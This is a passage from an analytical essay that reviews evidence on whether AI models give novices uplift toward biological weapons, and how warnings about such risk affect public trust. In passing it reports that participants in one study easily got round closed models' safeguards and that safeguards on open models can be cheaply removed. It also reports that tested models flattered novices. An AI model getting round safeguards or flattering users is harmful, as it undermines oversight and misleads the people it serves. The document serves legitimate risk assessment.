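| 350 questions on solving practical problems in virology | No better than earlier models | Every model tested, including GPT-4o, beat the average person's 40% |
| 108 open questions on faulty laboratory instructions | The best of the models tested | Below the median expert's 42% |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Above 63% but not above 80% | 63% was the 80th percentile of PhD experts, and 80% was the experts' consensus score |

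The first test was no longer informative because an older model already scored above the human average. The third tested practical knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which cannot show whether anyone could use the answers in a laboratory. None of the tests compared people using the agent with people using only the internet.

OpenAI also gave seven specialists a version of the agent that did not refuse requests. After using it for three to five hours each, they thought it would most help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They expected an undergraduate with some biology to need practical skills as well, and warned that the agent's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. They therefore expected less benefit for the complete novices of the 2023 headlines, though they worried about a resourceful novice who persisted.

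Fortune (2025) reported that the new classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. OpenAI had said only that it could not exclude this. As with the MIT exercise two years earlier, a journalist had presented a precaution as a finding. In August, OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same classification, calling the decision "a precautionary approach" and repeating that it lacked definitive evidence.

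### What the company tests could show

That June, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, examined the evidence behind such decisions. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed what eight companies had published and found that automatically graded lists of questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models soon answered nearly every question correctly on most of the public lists. A poor score on such a test is reassuring, but Ho and Berg thought a good one was ambiguous, because no list of questions captures the complications of real work.

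Ho and Berg knew much less about the other tests. Anthropic had defined significant additional risk in its planning trial as a score five times that of the internet group. That group scored 25%, so the threshold was 125%, but the company did not say whether scores could exceed 100%. Some secrecy about the grading was reasonable because the criteria might help an attacker, but disclosing the maximum score would not. As far as Ho and Berg knew, four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published no biological tests.

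Ho and Berg concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, yet they thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in raising its safeguards. These judgements are compatible. A company needs less proof to block a narrow range of answers than a legislator needs to forbid a release, because a mistake would do less harm. Ho and Berg also pointed out that a company may have reason to test or report too little, since finding a danger obliges it to spend money on safeguards. The critics of 2023 had mostly suspected companies of exaggerating the dangers.

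The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, listed no controlled trial with human participants for the six other companies it assessed in July 2025, although OpenAI and Meta had each run one in 2024. Outside researchers ran two of the most useful trials, which had very different results with models of the same generation.

Zhang and colleagues gave novices computer-based biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI, and another 47 with programming experience usually did one task each. AI raised the novices' accuracy roughly fourfold (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with an expert comparison, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may make the novices look better than they were. AI alone often did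 better than novices using it, so the novices were not getting the best results from their tools.

### The laboratory trial

For the other trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston who had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they came to a laboratory for four hours each weekday to attempt five substitute tasks. Three of these formed a core sequence that stood in for making a virus.

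The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the programs that normally block dangerous answers. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before the assignment, but no training in the laboratory work. Participants got a goal for each task, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of supplies, some of them irrelevant. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them, and the researchers had registered their main measure in advance.

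Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have greatly reduced the success rate or raised it to more than two and a half times the internet group's rate.

So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed even a substantial benefit from AI. Given five successes in the internet group, at least 13 people in the AI group (17%) would have had to succeed for the difference to be significant. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17%. For the usual 80% chance of detection, the true success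 rate with AI would have had to be roughly 20%, three times the rate without it.

The researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and the experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. All of them overestimated how many novices in both groups would succeed. They also expected AI to more than double the success rate, which the trial did not find.

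Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make a novice 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval (a range with a 95% probability of containing the true value, under the model) of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was 86%. For the core sequence, the estimated ratio was 1.32, which would raise the internet group's success rate from 6.6% to about 9%, or roughly two more successes per hundred people. Since the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the trial's low numbers, it is better treated as a guide for the next study than as a finding of uplift.

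There were other signs that AI helped. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across the later tasks. On the easiest of the core tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 80% against 63%. The AI group also finished that task about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues suggested that people who get further may be more likely to succeed eventually, which is plausible for someone with more than eight weeks. The AI group was behind only at the completion of another core task, so its early lead did not always last.

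On that task the models often produced wrong answers. People with AI asked for materials sooner than people without it but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, people using AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

The trial could overstate or understate the risk from a real attacker. It provided the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and it split the work into simplified pieces. But a determined attacker would have more time and perhaps more skill with AI, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. Hong and colleagues warned against using their results to estimate the worst case. Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry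 body, funded the trial. Each had a representative on the advisory board, but neither had authority over the design.

Anthropic also found no uplift in an earlier laboratory pilot with only eight people, but all the participants did surprisingly well. The company took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be a smaller obstacle than many had suggested. The larger trial gives that idea limited support. More than half of the internet group managed a core task that experts had expected to depend on tacit knowledge, but very few people in either group finished the whole sequence.

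### From test scores to expected deaths

Trials measure uplift, but governments also need an estimate of marginal risk. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) proposed a way to estimate marginal risk from uplift. Luca Righetti, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, was also a senior author of the laboratory trial, so the two works are not fully independent.

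He considered only individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic, and built his estimate from six quantities:

- the number of people with each level of training
- the share of them who could make a dangerous virus in a laboratory
- the share whom the authorities or other defences would stop
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic
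- the number of people an epidemic would kill.

Righetti then asked what would change if a future AI system could coach people in both laboratory work and planning. He assumed that the share of science graduates able to make a virus of moderate complexity would rise from about 1% to 11%. He also assumed that a larger share of people without a biology doctorate would try, though still well under one in a million each year. He kept the chance of an epidemic at about 20% and the central estimate of deaths at 2.5 million.

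On these assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by such an attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% range for the 1% figure runs from 0.15%, his central estimate without AI, to 13%. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the model and gave their own figures. Their median estimates were a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% in the yearly chance and from 2,000 to 8,000 in expected deaths.

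Nobody can check these totals against past epidemics, because there is no record of epidemics caused by attacks of this kind. The method is useful because it shows where people disagree. Someone who thinks hardly anyone wants to start an epidemic can lower the fourth quantity and see how much risk remains.

Righetti's threshold for laboratory help was a rise of ten percentage points in a randomised trial. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the AI group's success rate was 1.4 points lower than the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 10 points lower to 7 points higher. This suggests that the models of mid-2025 were below his threshold for novices like these, working for eight weeks on simplified tasks. The trial could easily have missed a smaller rise, which would still add some risk in his model.

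### The argument in 2026

Early in 2026, Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* asked specialists why biological attacks are so rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology pointed out that people with the skill to use a biological weapon do not necessarily want to. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological sciences each year, yet its deadliest modern biological attack killed five people, in 2001. She also noted that there had been fewer than a couple of dozen such attacks in history, too few to show whether a lack of knowledge is what prevents more of them.

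Batalis's point about motive is the best part of the sceptics' case, because better models don't weaken it. Ho and Berg had described two other objections, that making a weapon takes physical skill and that it takes expensive facilities. They thought some sceptics overstated the first, since virologists did not rate physical skill as much more important than other obstacles, and they noted that many people already have access to suitable laboratories. The point about motive also has a limit. Doctoral training selects people with careers to protect, so their restraint may not tell us how an angry person without a career would behave if the same ability became easy to get. Amodei made that argument in an essay quoted by Transformer. He feared that a powerful AI could give "malicious (but otherwise average) people" the ability to kill on a large scale, though he, like everyone else, was guessing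 how many such people there are.

The companies' statements had become more worried, though their evidence about novices was still mixed. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it justified the third safety level by the model's demonstrated abilities, whereas in 2025 it had cited only uncertainty. It still judged the fourth level unnecessary, and wrote that it was not sure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift. In December 2025 OpenAI had described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm, which implies that the model could not yet do so. When experts tried to get Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro to help with biological threats, the models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices, flattering them, leaving out detail and showing poor strategic judgement.

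Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices, although the warnings of 2023 had mostly been about novices. An attacker who already has training and a laboratory can recognise a model's wrong answers and faces fewer obstacles. The published tests measured this danger less well, because the largest trials recruited novices and the companies mostly relied on specialists' opinions to assess the risk from skilled attackers.

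In August 2026 RAND published nine recommendations for preventing AI-enabled biological attacks. The lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*) that AI was advancing very quickly in biology but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". In December 2025 other RAND researchers had written that the models then available already increased the risk. The two statements are compatible, since a risk can rise without crossing a threshold, but quoting only one would mislead readers about what RAND's researchers thought.

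### Open models

The case against releasing weights had depended on forecasts of what later models would do. By mid-2025 such models existed, at least as closed systems. Soon after Opus 4 appeared, Ryan Greenblatt, who works on the risk that people will lose control of AI, published an estimate of the harm from releasing an equally capable model. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, he estimated that open models able to significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation.

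The figure of 100,000 deaths a year is an average over possible years, most of which would have no deaths from this cause. Greenblatt used COVID-19, which he said had killed about 30 million people, as his example, and supposed that open models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of 0.1 percentage points gives 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 requires an increase of about 0.33 percentage points, or some chance of worse pandemics. Greenblatt expected worse pandemics to account for much of the risk, partly because one well-publicised attack might inspire others, as mass shootings do.

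His estimate also assumes that the released model is above the threshold, though he put the chance that OpenAI's o3 was above it at perhaps 35%, even with skilled use. It compares the release with a world in which no such open model exists and closed models have good safeguards, and it assumes that at least a few slightly competent people would try. Greenblatt called the number very uncertain and believed it was similar to relevant experts' estimates.

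Righetti's central estimate was much lower, at 12,000 extra deaths a year, mainly because he expected far fewer deaths per epidemic, although his model gave a larger rise in the chance of an epidemic (0.85 percentage points). Greenblatt also counted a wider range of attackers. Greenblatt's figure is still within Righetti's range for expected deaths with AI, about 1,200 to 305,000 a year.

Greenblatt did not conclude that people should campaign against releasing such models. He thought an AI system escaping human control was a much larger danger, which he gave roughly a 30% chance. He expected open weights to reduce that danger by letting outside researchers study powerful models and by raising public awareness of them. He judged that this benefit probably outweighed even 100,000 expected deaths a year, but considered it too uncertain to justify campaigning for release. He would object to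 releasing models that could greatly speed up AI research or the development of new biological weapons.

One reader doubted the benefit to safety research, because safety researchers had hardly used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones. If so, a developer could release only its small models and keep most of the benefit. Greenblatt wanted anyone who did release a capable model to remove virology from its training text first, which he guessed might cut the risk to a half or a third. A commenter on 1a3orn's audit had suggested this in 2023, but Greenblatt accepted that terrorists could train the material back in.

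The laboratory trial tested closed models, but it has some bearing on open ones because its participants used models without the usual filters. Their access was closer to that of someone with downloaded weights than to that of an ordinary customer. NTIA had used the example of open models trailing closed ones by a year. With that lag, models comparable to those in the trial would have been available to download by the summer of 2026, and the best laboratory evidence about them would be a null result that could have missed a doubling of the odds. Beam's small planning trial, which compared it only with another open model, does not resolve that uncertainty.

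The risk that an open release adds also depends on how well closed models are protected. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. If it was that easy to get such information from closed models, an open model of equal ability would have added little risk. The filters that Anthropic introduced with Opus 4 change this comparison. The better such filters work, the more an attacker gains from an open model of equal ability, so the marginal risk of releasing weights can rise even if the models do not improve.

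Some of the concern has moved to specialised biological tools, most of which are open. Guerra told Axios that open tools and data worried her more than proprietary ones. Transformer reported that RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, found no correlation between how easily a tool could be misused and whether it was open. Developers can't withdraw open tools once they have released them.

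Transformer also reported that no AI-enabled biological attack had yet happened, which would include attacks using open models. The lack of attacks is weak evidence about the forecasts, because even if the yearly chance of an epidemic were 1%, as in Righetti's scenario with AI, there would be about a 97% chance of three years without one.

### Verdicts on the claims of 2023

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
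|---|---|---|
| Headlines: chatbots allow untrained people to create pandemic viruses | Wrong | Models two years newer did not measurably help novices complete a simplified version of the work |
| Soice and colleagues: models will make dangerous pathogens widely accessible once someone identifies them | Unproven | About one novice in 20 finished the core tasks with AI, in a laboratory that supplied everything |
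| Anthropic: the effects are "likely small today, but growing relatively fast" | Borne out for written work | Small studies of 2023 models found no significant gain, and tests of 2025 models found large ones |
| Amodei: within two to three years, a substantial risk that AI fills in all the missing steps | Borne out for planning, early for laboratory work | Companies could not rule out the danger, but the trial found no significant help with the full sequence |
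| Tristan Harris: Llama 2 gave better weapons guidance than anything online | Unproven | He published no comparison |
| Gopal and colleagues: anyone can cheaply remove an open model's safeguards | Borne out | Developers did so in 2023, at least for safeguards added by fine-tuning |
| Gopal and colleagues: future open models will do more harm than good | Unproven | The estimates of harm rely on guesses about attackers, and the benefits are disputed |
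| Seger and colleagues: it is prudent to assume that the next generation could be dangerous enough | Early | Anthropic and OpenAI first took this precaution in 2025, for closed models |

The verdict on Amodei is the most debatable. He warned of a "substantial risk", and in May 2025, 22 months after he testified, his company, Anthropic, decided that it could not rule one out. Anthropic is not an independent judge of his forecast, but Ho and Berg reached a similar conclusion from outside the company. His forecast also depended on what safeguards were in place, and Anthropic and OpenAI had added stronger ones by the time it came due, so the absence of an attack does not count against him.

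His claim is weakest in the phrase "all the missing steps". Laboratory work was the step sceptics such as Ouagrham-Gormley had emphasised in 2023, and the evidence on it is the least favourable to him. However, the trial ended in August 2025, about a month after his earliest date, so its results cannot show what the models of 2026 would have done. The verdict of "early" is therefore provisional, and the fairest way to test it would be a trial of the same design with models from the summer of 2026.

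The open-weight warnings combined an engineering claim, which was sound from the start, with a claim about harm. The claim about harm has become more plausible as models have improved, but its supporters still need evidence that a model anyone can download gives an attacker substantially more help than a protected one would. Gopal and colleagues wrote "will" when the evidence supported only "might", as it still does three years later.

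## Whether trust fell, and how the uncertainty could have been stated

Readers who notice an advocate writing "will" where the evidence supports only "might" may trust that advocate less. Roose and others thought people who warned about AI had lost credibility this way, but pollsters have measured the public's worry about AI much more thoroughly than its trust in the people giving the warnings.

### The public

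The Pew Research Center has asked US adults every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the latest answers, from 3,488 people in June 2026. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

| Group | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
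|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Ages 18 to 29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| Ages 50 to 64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |

Concern rose by 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT spread and the warnings began. It then stayed level through the null results of 2024, the veto of SB 1047 and the disappointment over GPT-5. If many people had decided that AI was harmless, the figure should have dropped. The average hides opposite movements by age. After 2023, concern fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64 and rose by 13 points among people under 30.

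People can worry about AI without trusting those who warn about it. Someone may think that advocates exaggerated the danger of biological weapons and still fear for their job. In the 2026 survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among its possible worries about AI. People may rank it last because they disbelieve the warnings or because they have heard little about them.

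The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania came closer to measuring trust. In February 2024, weeks after RAND and OpenAI published their null results, it asked half of a survey panel about "scientists working on artificial intelligence" (*ASK Trust in Science Surveys 2023*, 2024). Only 23% agreed that these scientists provide unbiased conclusions, and 38% disagreed (Slashdot, *Survey Finds Public Perception of Scientists' Credibility Has Slipped*). About 35% thought that AI scientists' findings benefited people like them, compared with 44% for climate scientists and 60% for scientists in general.

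Those figures are low, but they are a poor measure of how much overstatement damaged credibility. "AI scientists" includes both the engineers who build chatbots and the researchers who warn about them. Dror Walter, Yotam Ophir and their co-authors found in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) that the harsher view of AI scientists came mainly from a belief that their work was causing unintended consequences. People who believe that have accepted part of the advocates' case. One survey also can't show that trust fell, because nobody knows what the same people would have answered a year earlier.

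Trust in scientists in general was already falling. Pew found that 73% of Americans trusted scientists to act for the public good in 2023, down from 87% in 2020. *The surprising truth about trust in science*, which reports these figures, describes a wider loss of trust in civic institutions. A later decline in trust in AI researchers could simply be part of that trend.

An experiment could separate the two. Researchers would show every participant a headline from 2023, show a randomly chosen half the null results too, and then ask everyone how much they trust people who warn about AI. About 400 people in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations. A sample as large as Pew's could detect an effect half that size. The experiment would be much cheaper than any of the uplift trials and would directly measure what critics and advocates have been arguing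 about.

### Legislators and experts

The evidence about policymakers is a handful of remarks. An anonymous official told Politico that Tristan Harris's claim about Llama 2 had fallen flat, and Krishnan was reportedly angry when the forecast date in *AI 2027* moved. Lofgren complained about thin evidence but did not accuse any advocate of misleading her, and California's legislature passed SB 1047 anyway.

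Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that policymakers now either lean into AI safety or push back against it. She blamed the money pouring into both camps. Campaign funds backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump have labelled the AI safety community "doomers". Such polarisation can lead legislators to dismiss a warning without checking it, so it would probably have hurt careful advocates too.

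Technical experts were better able to check the claims, and some did. After 1a3orn's audit, a co-author of the hackathon paper conceded the main criticism, a co-author of the paper by Seger and colleagues welcomed another criticism, and at least one reader concluded that tests of biological risk looked biased. This is the best-documented loss of credibility, because it involves named papers, a specific gap in the evidence and people who changed their view of the work, but it was confined to one forum. Reporting an unwelcome result could also raise trust, as a reader of Lizka's summary said RAND's null result had done for their view of research on the dangers of language models.

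Surveys do not show AI experts as a group turning against the warnings. The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote, without citing a survey, that most of them see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. But more than a third of respondents to the larger AI Impacts survey gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Both could be true, because someone can see a 10% chance of disaster over many decades without expecting one soon. Experts are also more hopeful than the public about everyday uses of AI. Pew found that 73% of AI experts and 23% of the public expected it to improve how people do their jobs, according to The Next Web (2026).

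### What false alarms do

Weather forecasters have worried for decades that false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings, and they issue enough warnings to study the effect. About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports the best controlled test, which analysed the decisions of 354 students who played the manager of a road maintenance company. On each of 60 nights, a student could pay $1,000 to salt the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting saved money on average whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%. A computer advised most of the students to salt when the chance of freezing reached a threshold, which was 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%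 depending on the student. Lower thresholds produced more false alarms.

*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), the dissertation that includes this experiment, reports the average results. Students rated their trust from 1 to 6. The compliance score compares how often students followed the advice with how often students who got no advice made the same choices, so a score of 1.00 means the advice made no difference.

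| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salting | False alarms, as a share of all advice to salt | Trust | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Students who received the most false alarms trusted the forecasts less (by about 0.3 standard deviations) and followed the advice less often (by about 0.5) than those whose computer used the 20% threshold. *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), a press release from the Society for Risk Analysis, which publishes the journal, calls the cry wolf effect moderate. The students with the fewest false alarms trusted the forecasts most but ignored the advice, perhaps because it had failed to warn them of some freezing nights.

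Half of the students who got advice also saw the probability of freezing. At the 20% threshold, those who saw it followed the advice more often (1.20 against 1.11) and made clearly better decisions. Their trust was also higher (2.83 against 2.42), though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. By contrast, raising the threshold from 20% to 30%, which reduced false alarms, had no significant effect on trust, compliance or the quality of decisions.

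An earlier experiment in the dissertation is relevant to the credibility of AI forecasts. Students' trust did not recover when a run of good forecasts followed a run of poor ones. Forecasts that included a probability kept more trust than single-number forecasts.

Studies of real tornadoes disagree about whether people behave this way outside the laboratory:

- *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compares tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher, with other factors held constant.
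- Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of severe weather. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. If the researchers measured the share in percentage points, their coefficient implies that ten more points of false alarms cut the odds of acting by about 18%. They urged "significant caution" about this result.
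- Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states and found that the actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people took action.

The false alarm rate varied little among Lim and colleagues' respondents. On average, about 87% of the warnings in their counties were false alarms, and for about 30% of respondents every warning was. If trust falls mostly with the first few false alarms, a survey of places that have already had many would miss the drop.

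Neither survey found that people knew how often the warnings in their area were false. In the survey by Trainor and colleagues, about 65% rated the frequency of false alarms 1 or 2 out of 10, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. More than four fifths understood that a false alarm meant a predicted event that did not happen, and most of them volunteered an opinion on whether the warning had been justified. Many listeners therefore judge a warning partly by whether it was reasonable at the time.

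*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that missed events, like false alarms, lowered trust in the National Weather Service and people's intention to respond to later warnings. People who tell the public that a danger does not exist therefore risk their credibility too. RAND came to opposite conclusions about the models of the day in its January 2024 newsletter and its December 2025 report. Models had improved in between, but a reader who remembers only the newsletter may feel misled.

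### What stating uncertainty does

Many scientists and journalists fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people in all. In the first experiment, everyone read a short text containing a number, such as an official estimate that 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. One group read only that, a second also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third also read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

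Combining the first four experiments gave the following changes, compared with stating no uncertainty at all.

| How the text stated the uncertainty | Change in trust in the number | Change in trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range with a central estimate | −0.15 standard deviations | −0.03 |
| A sentence saying that the figure was uncertain | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Stating the uncertainty as a range barely reduced trust in the source, while stating it in a vague sentence reduced it a little. The researchers then tested this on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of a real article on unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" after the 3.9% figure made readers see the number as less certain, but did not significantly change their trust in it or in the statisticians.

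The word "estimated" did not make readers see a figure as uncertain. If "could" and "may" work the same way, the qualifiers in the 2023 papers may have protected their authors from criticism without telling readers much. In an experiment about migration, a politically contested subject, people who disliked immigration trusted the figures less but reacted to the uncertainty the same way as everyone else.

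Lauren Howe, Jon Krosnick and their co-authors studied predictions, which are closer to the case of AI. *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (De Witte, 2019) describes their experiment, in which 1,174 American adults read a statement about rising seas. Some read only the most likely rise over the next century, about 4 feet. Others also read that it could be as little as 1 foot or as much as 7. The share who reported high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points larger in the second group.

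Half of the participants then read a further sentence, which warned that storm surges could make the effects worse "in unpredictable ways". This warning wiped out the gain, and the share with high trust was 4.9 points smaller than among people who had read only the most likely figure. These results held across education levels and political parties. People seem to accept a limit on what scientists know when the scientists can say how large it is, and to lose confidence when they can't.

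### How far this applies to AI

Each road manager in LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment received 60 warnings and learned within seconds whether each had been right. Nobody gets that kind of feedback on warnings about a pandemic that AI might help to cause. A forecast of an event with a one in a hundred chance per year will usually look like a false alarm, and people who have heard only one such forecast can't tell whether the forecaster was careful. We therefore can't infer from the experiment how much trust an advocate loses when an attack doesn't come, though it does suggest that listeners lose more trust after a false alarm if they weren't told the odds.

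Tornado warnings come from a government agency that has no rival issuing the opposite advice. Warnings about AI come from companies, campaigners and professors, and lobbyists search them for mistakes. Exaggeration probably damages credibility more in AI warnings, because lobbyists have a reason to find and repeat it. Most of the people in these experiments were students or members of the public, so the results may not carry over to legislators, who have staff to check claims and party positions to defend.

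The findings on ranges apply best to things that have been measured. Van der Bles and colleagues showed people the uncertainty around present facts, calculated from samples. OpenAI could have presented its January 2024 results in the same way, by giving the range of uplift its data allowed as well as reporting that no difference was significant. The 2023 forecasts had no such data, so a range for them would have to come from judgement, and one that was too narrow would be a new overstatement. Howe's finding about storm surges makes a narrow range tempting, because an advocate may lose more trust by admitting that nobody knows how large the biggest uncertainty is than by inventing a figure for it.

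The dissertation found a case where giving people probabilities led to worse decisions. When the chance of freezing was about 17% to 23%, just above the point at which salting was worthwhile in that earlier experiment, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature. The number sounded small, so they took the risk. The danger from AI and biology is similar, because it is unlikely in any year but would be very harmful if it happened. In a later experiment LeClerc gave students advice as well as the probability, and they no longer took more of these unwise risks than students with a plain forecast. People who warn of a rare disaster should therefore state both the odds and what they recommend.

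### Three claims rewritten

The table pairs three claims from 2023 with versions that follow this advice, each written in the original speaker's voice. Each new version uses only what the speaker could have known then, and includes the model, the comparison, a probability range, a date, and a result that would change the speaker's mind. The probabilities are illustrative because none of the speakers published any.

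| Claim | Wording of 2023 | Rewritten wording |
|---|---|---|
| The classroom exercise (Soice and colleagues, June) | Language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified" | "Three small groups without scientific training used GPT-4 and other chatbots for an hour and got planning advice about known pathogens. No group used only a search engine, so we don't know whether the chatbots helped. We see a 20% to 60% chance that by June 2025 a leading chatbot will improve novices' written plans by at least half a standard deviation over the internet alone. Developers should test for this before each release. If a trial with 64 people in each group ruled out a gain that large, we would go below 10%." |
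| Amodei's forecast (July) | A substantial risk that AI will fill in all the missing steps within two to three years, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place" | "The version of Claude that we have tested answers some expert questions well and others badly. We have not compared it with a search engine. If training keeps growing at today's pace, we see a 10% to 50% chance that by July 2026 a leading model without safeguards will raise novices' success in a harmless laboratory exercise by ten percentage points over the internet alone. Congress should require that test. If a trial of 2026 models ruled out a ten-point rise, we would withdraw the forecast." |
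| The open-weight warning (Gopal and colleagues, October) | Releasing more capable models will spread the ability to acquire biological weapons "no matter how robustly safeguarded" | "An outside developer removed the safeguards from the largest Llama 2 model for $200. We did not compare the model with the internet, so we do not claim that its release added risk. We see a 5% to 40% chance that by the end of 2026 an open model will raise novices' laboratory success by ten points over both the internet and the best protected closed model. Developers should insure against that. If trials ruled it out, or if people got round closed models' safeguards just as easily, we would drop the proposal." |

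The new claims are easier to check. Anthropic's 2025 planning trial and the study by Zhang and colleagues both found large gains for people using AI on written or computer-based work, so the first forecast would probably have been correct. Soice and colleagues could then have cited it as a success, whereas their original claim remains unproven.

The second forecast is still open. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues excluded a ten-point rise for mid-2025 models, but the forecast is about 2026 models. A trial would need about 140 people in each group, nearly twice as many as theirs, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 15%. Developers have since added safeguards, but the forecast specifies a model without them, so researchers can still test it in a laboratory with an unprotected model.

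For the open-weight claim, the closed model is the hardest part of the comparison to get right. Most participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues had little trouble bypassing closed models' safeguards. If the best filters were still as easy to bypass, the last condition would apply and the case for treating open models differently would weaken.

A single outcome can't show that a forecast of 10% to 50% was wrong, so each version also includes a result that would change the speaker's mind. If an advocate makes many such forecasts, readers can score them together by checking whether events given a 30% chance happen about three times in ten.

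The rewritten claims are several times longer than the originals, too long for a headline. Speakers can't control headlines, but they can supply a short sentence that includes the condition. Soice and colleagues might have said, "Chatbots told students about known pathogens, but nobody has tested whether a search engine would have done as well." If a journalist had shortened that to "Chatbots told students about known pathogens," it would still have been true.

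### Evidence that is too dangerous to publish

A speaker can make the rewritten claims only if they can describe the evidence. Anthropic withheld most of its evidence in 2023, and Gopal and colleagues withheld their checklist, because the details might help an attacker. That is a good reason to hide the tasks, the correct answers and the transcripts, but not the number of participants, what the control group used, the scoring scale or the size of the difference. The maximum score in Anthropic's planning trial, which Ho and Berg could not find out, is one of these harmless details.

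A team can publish its protocol before the experiment, including the groups, the main measure, the statistical test and the effect size it would consider worrying. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure this way, and OpenAI would have avoided much of its dispute with Marcus by doing the same. A team that must keep its answer key secret can publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. A reviewer allowed to see the key can later confirm that the team did not rewrite it after seeing the results.

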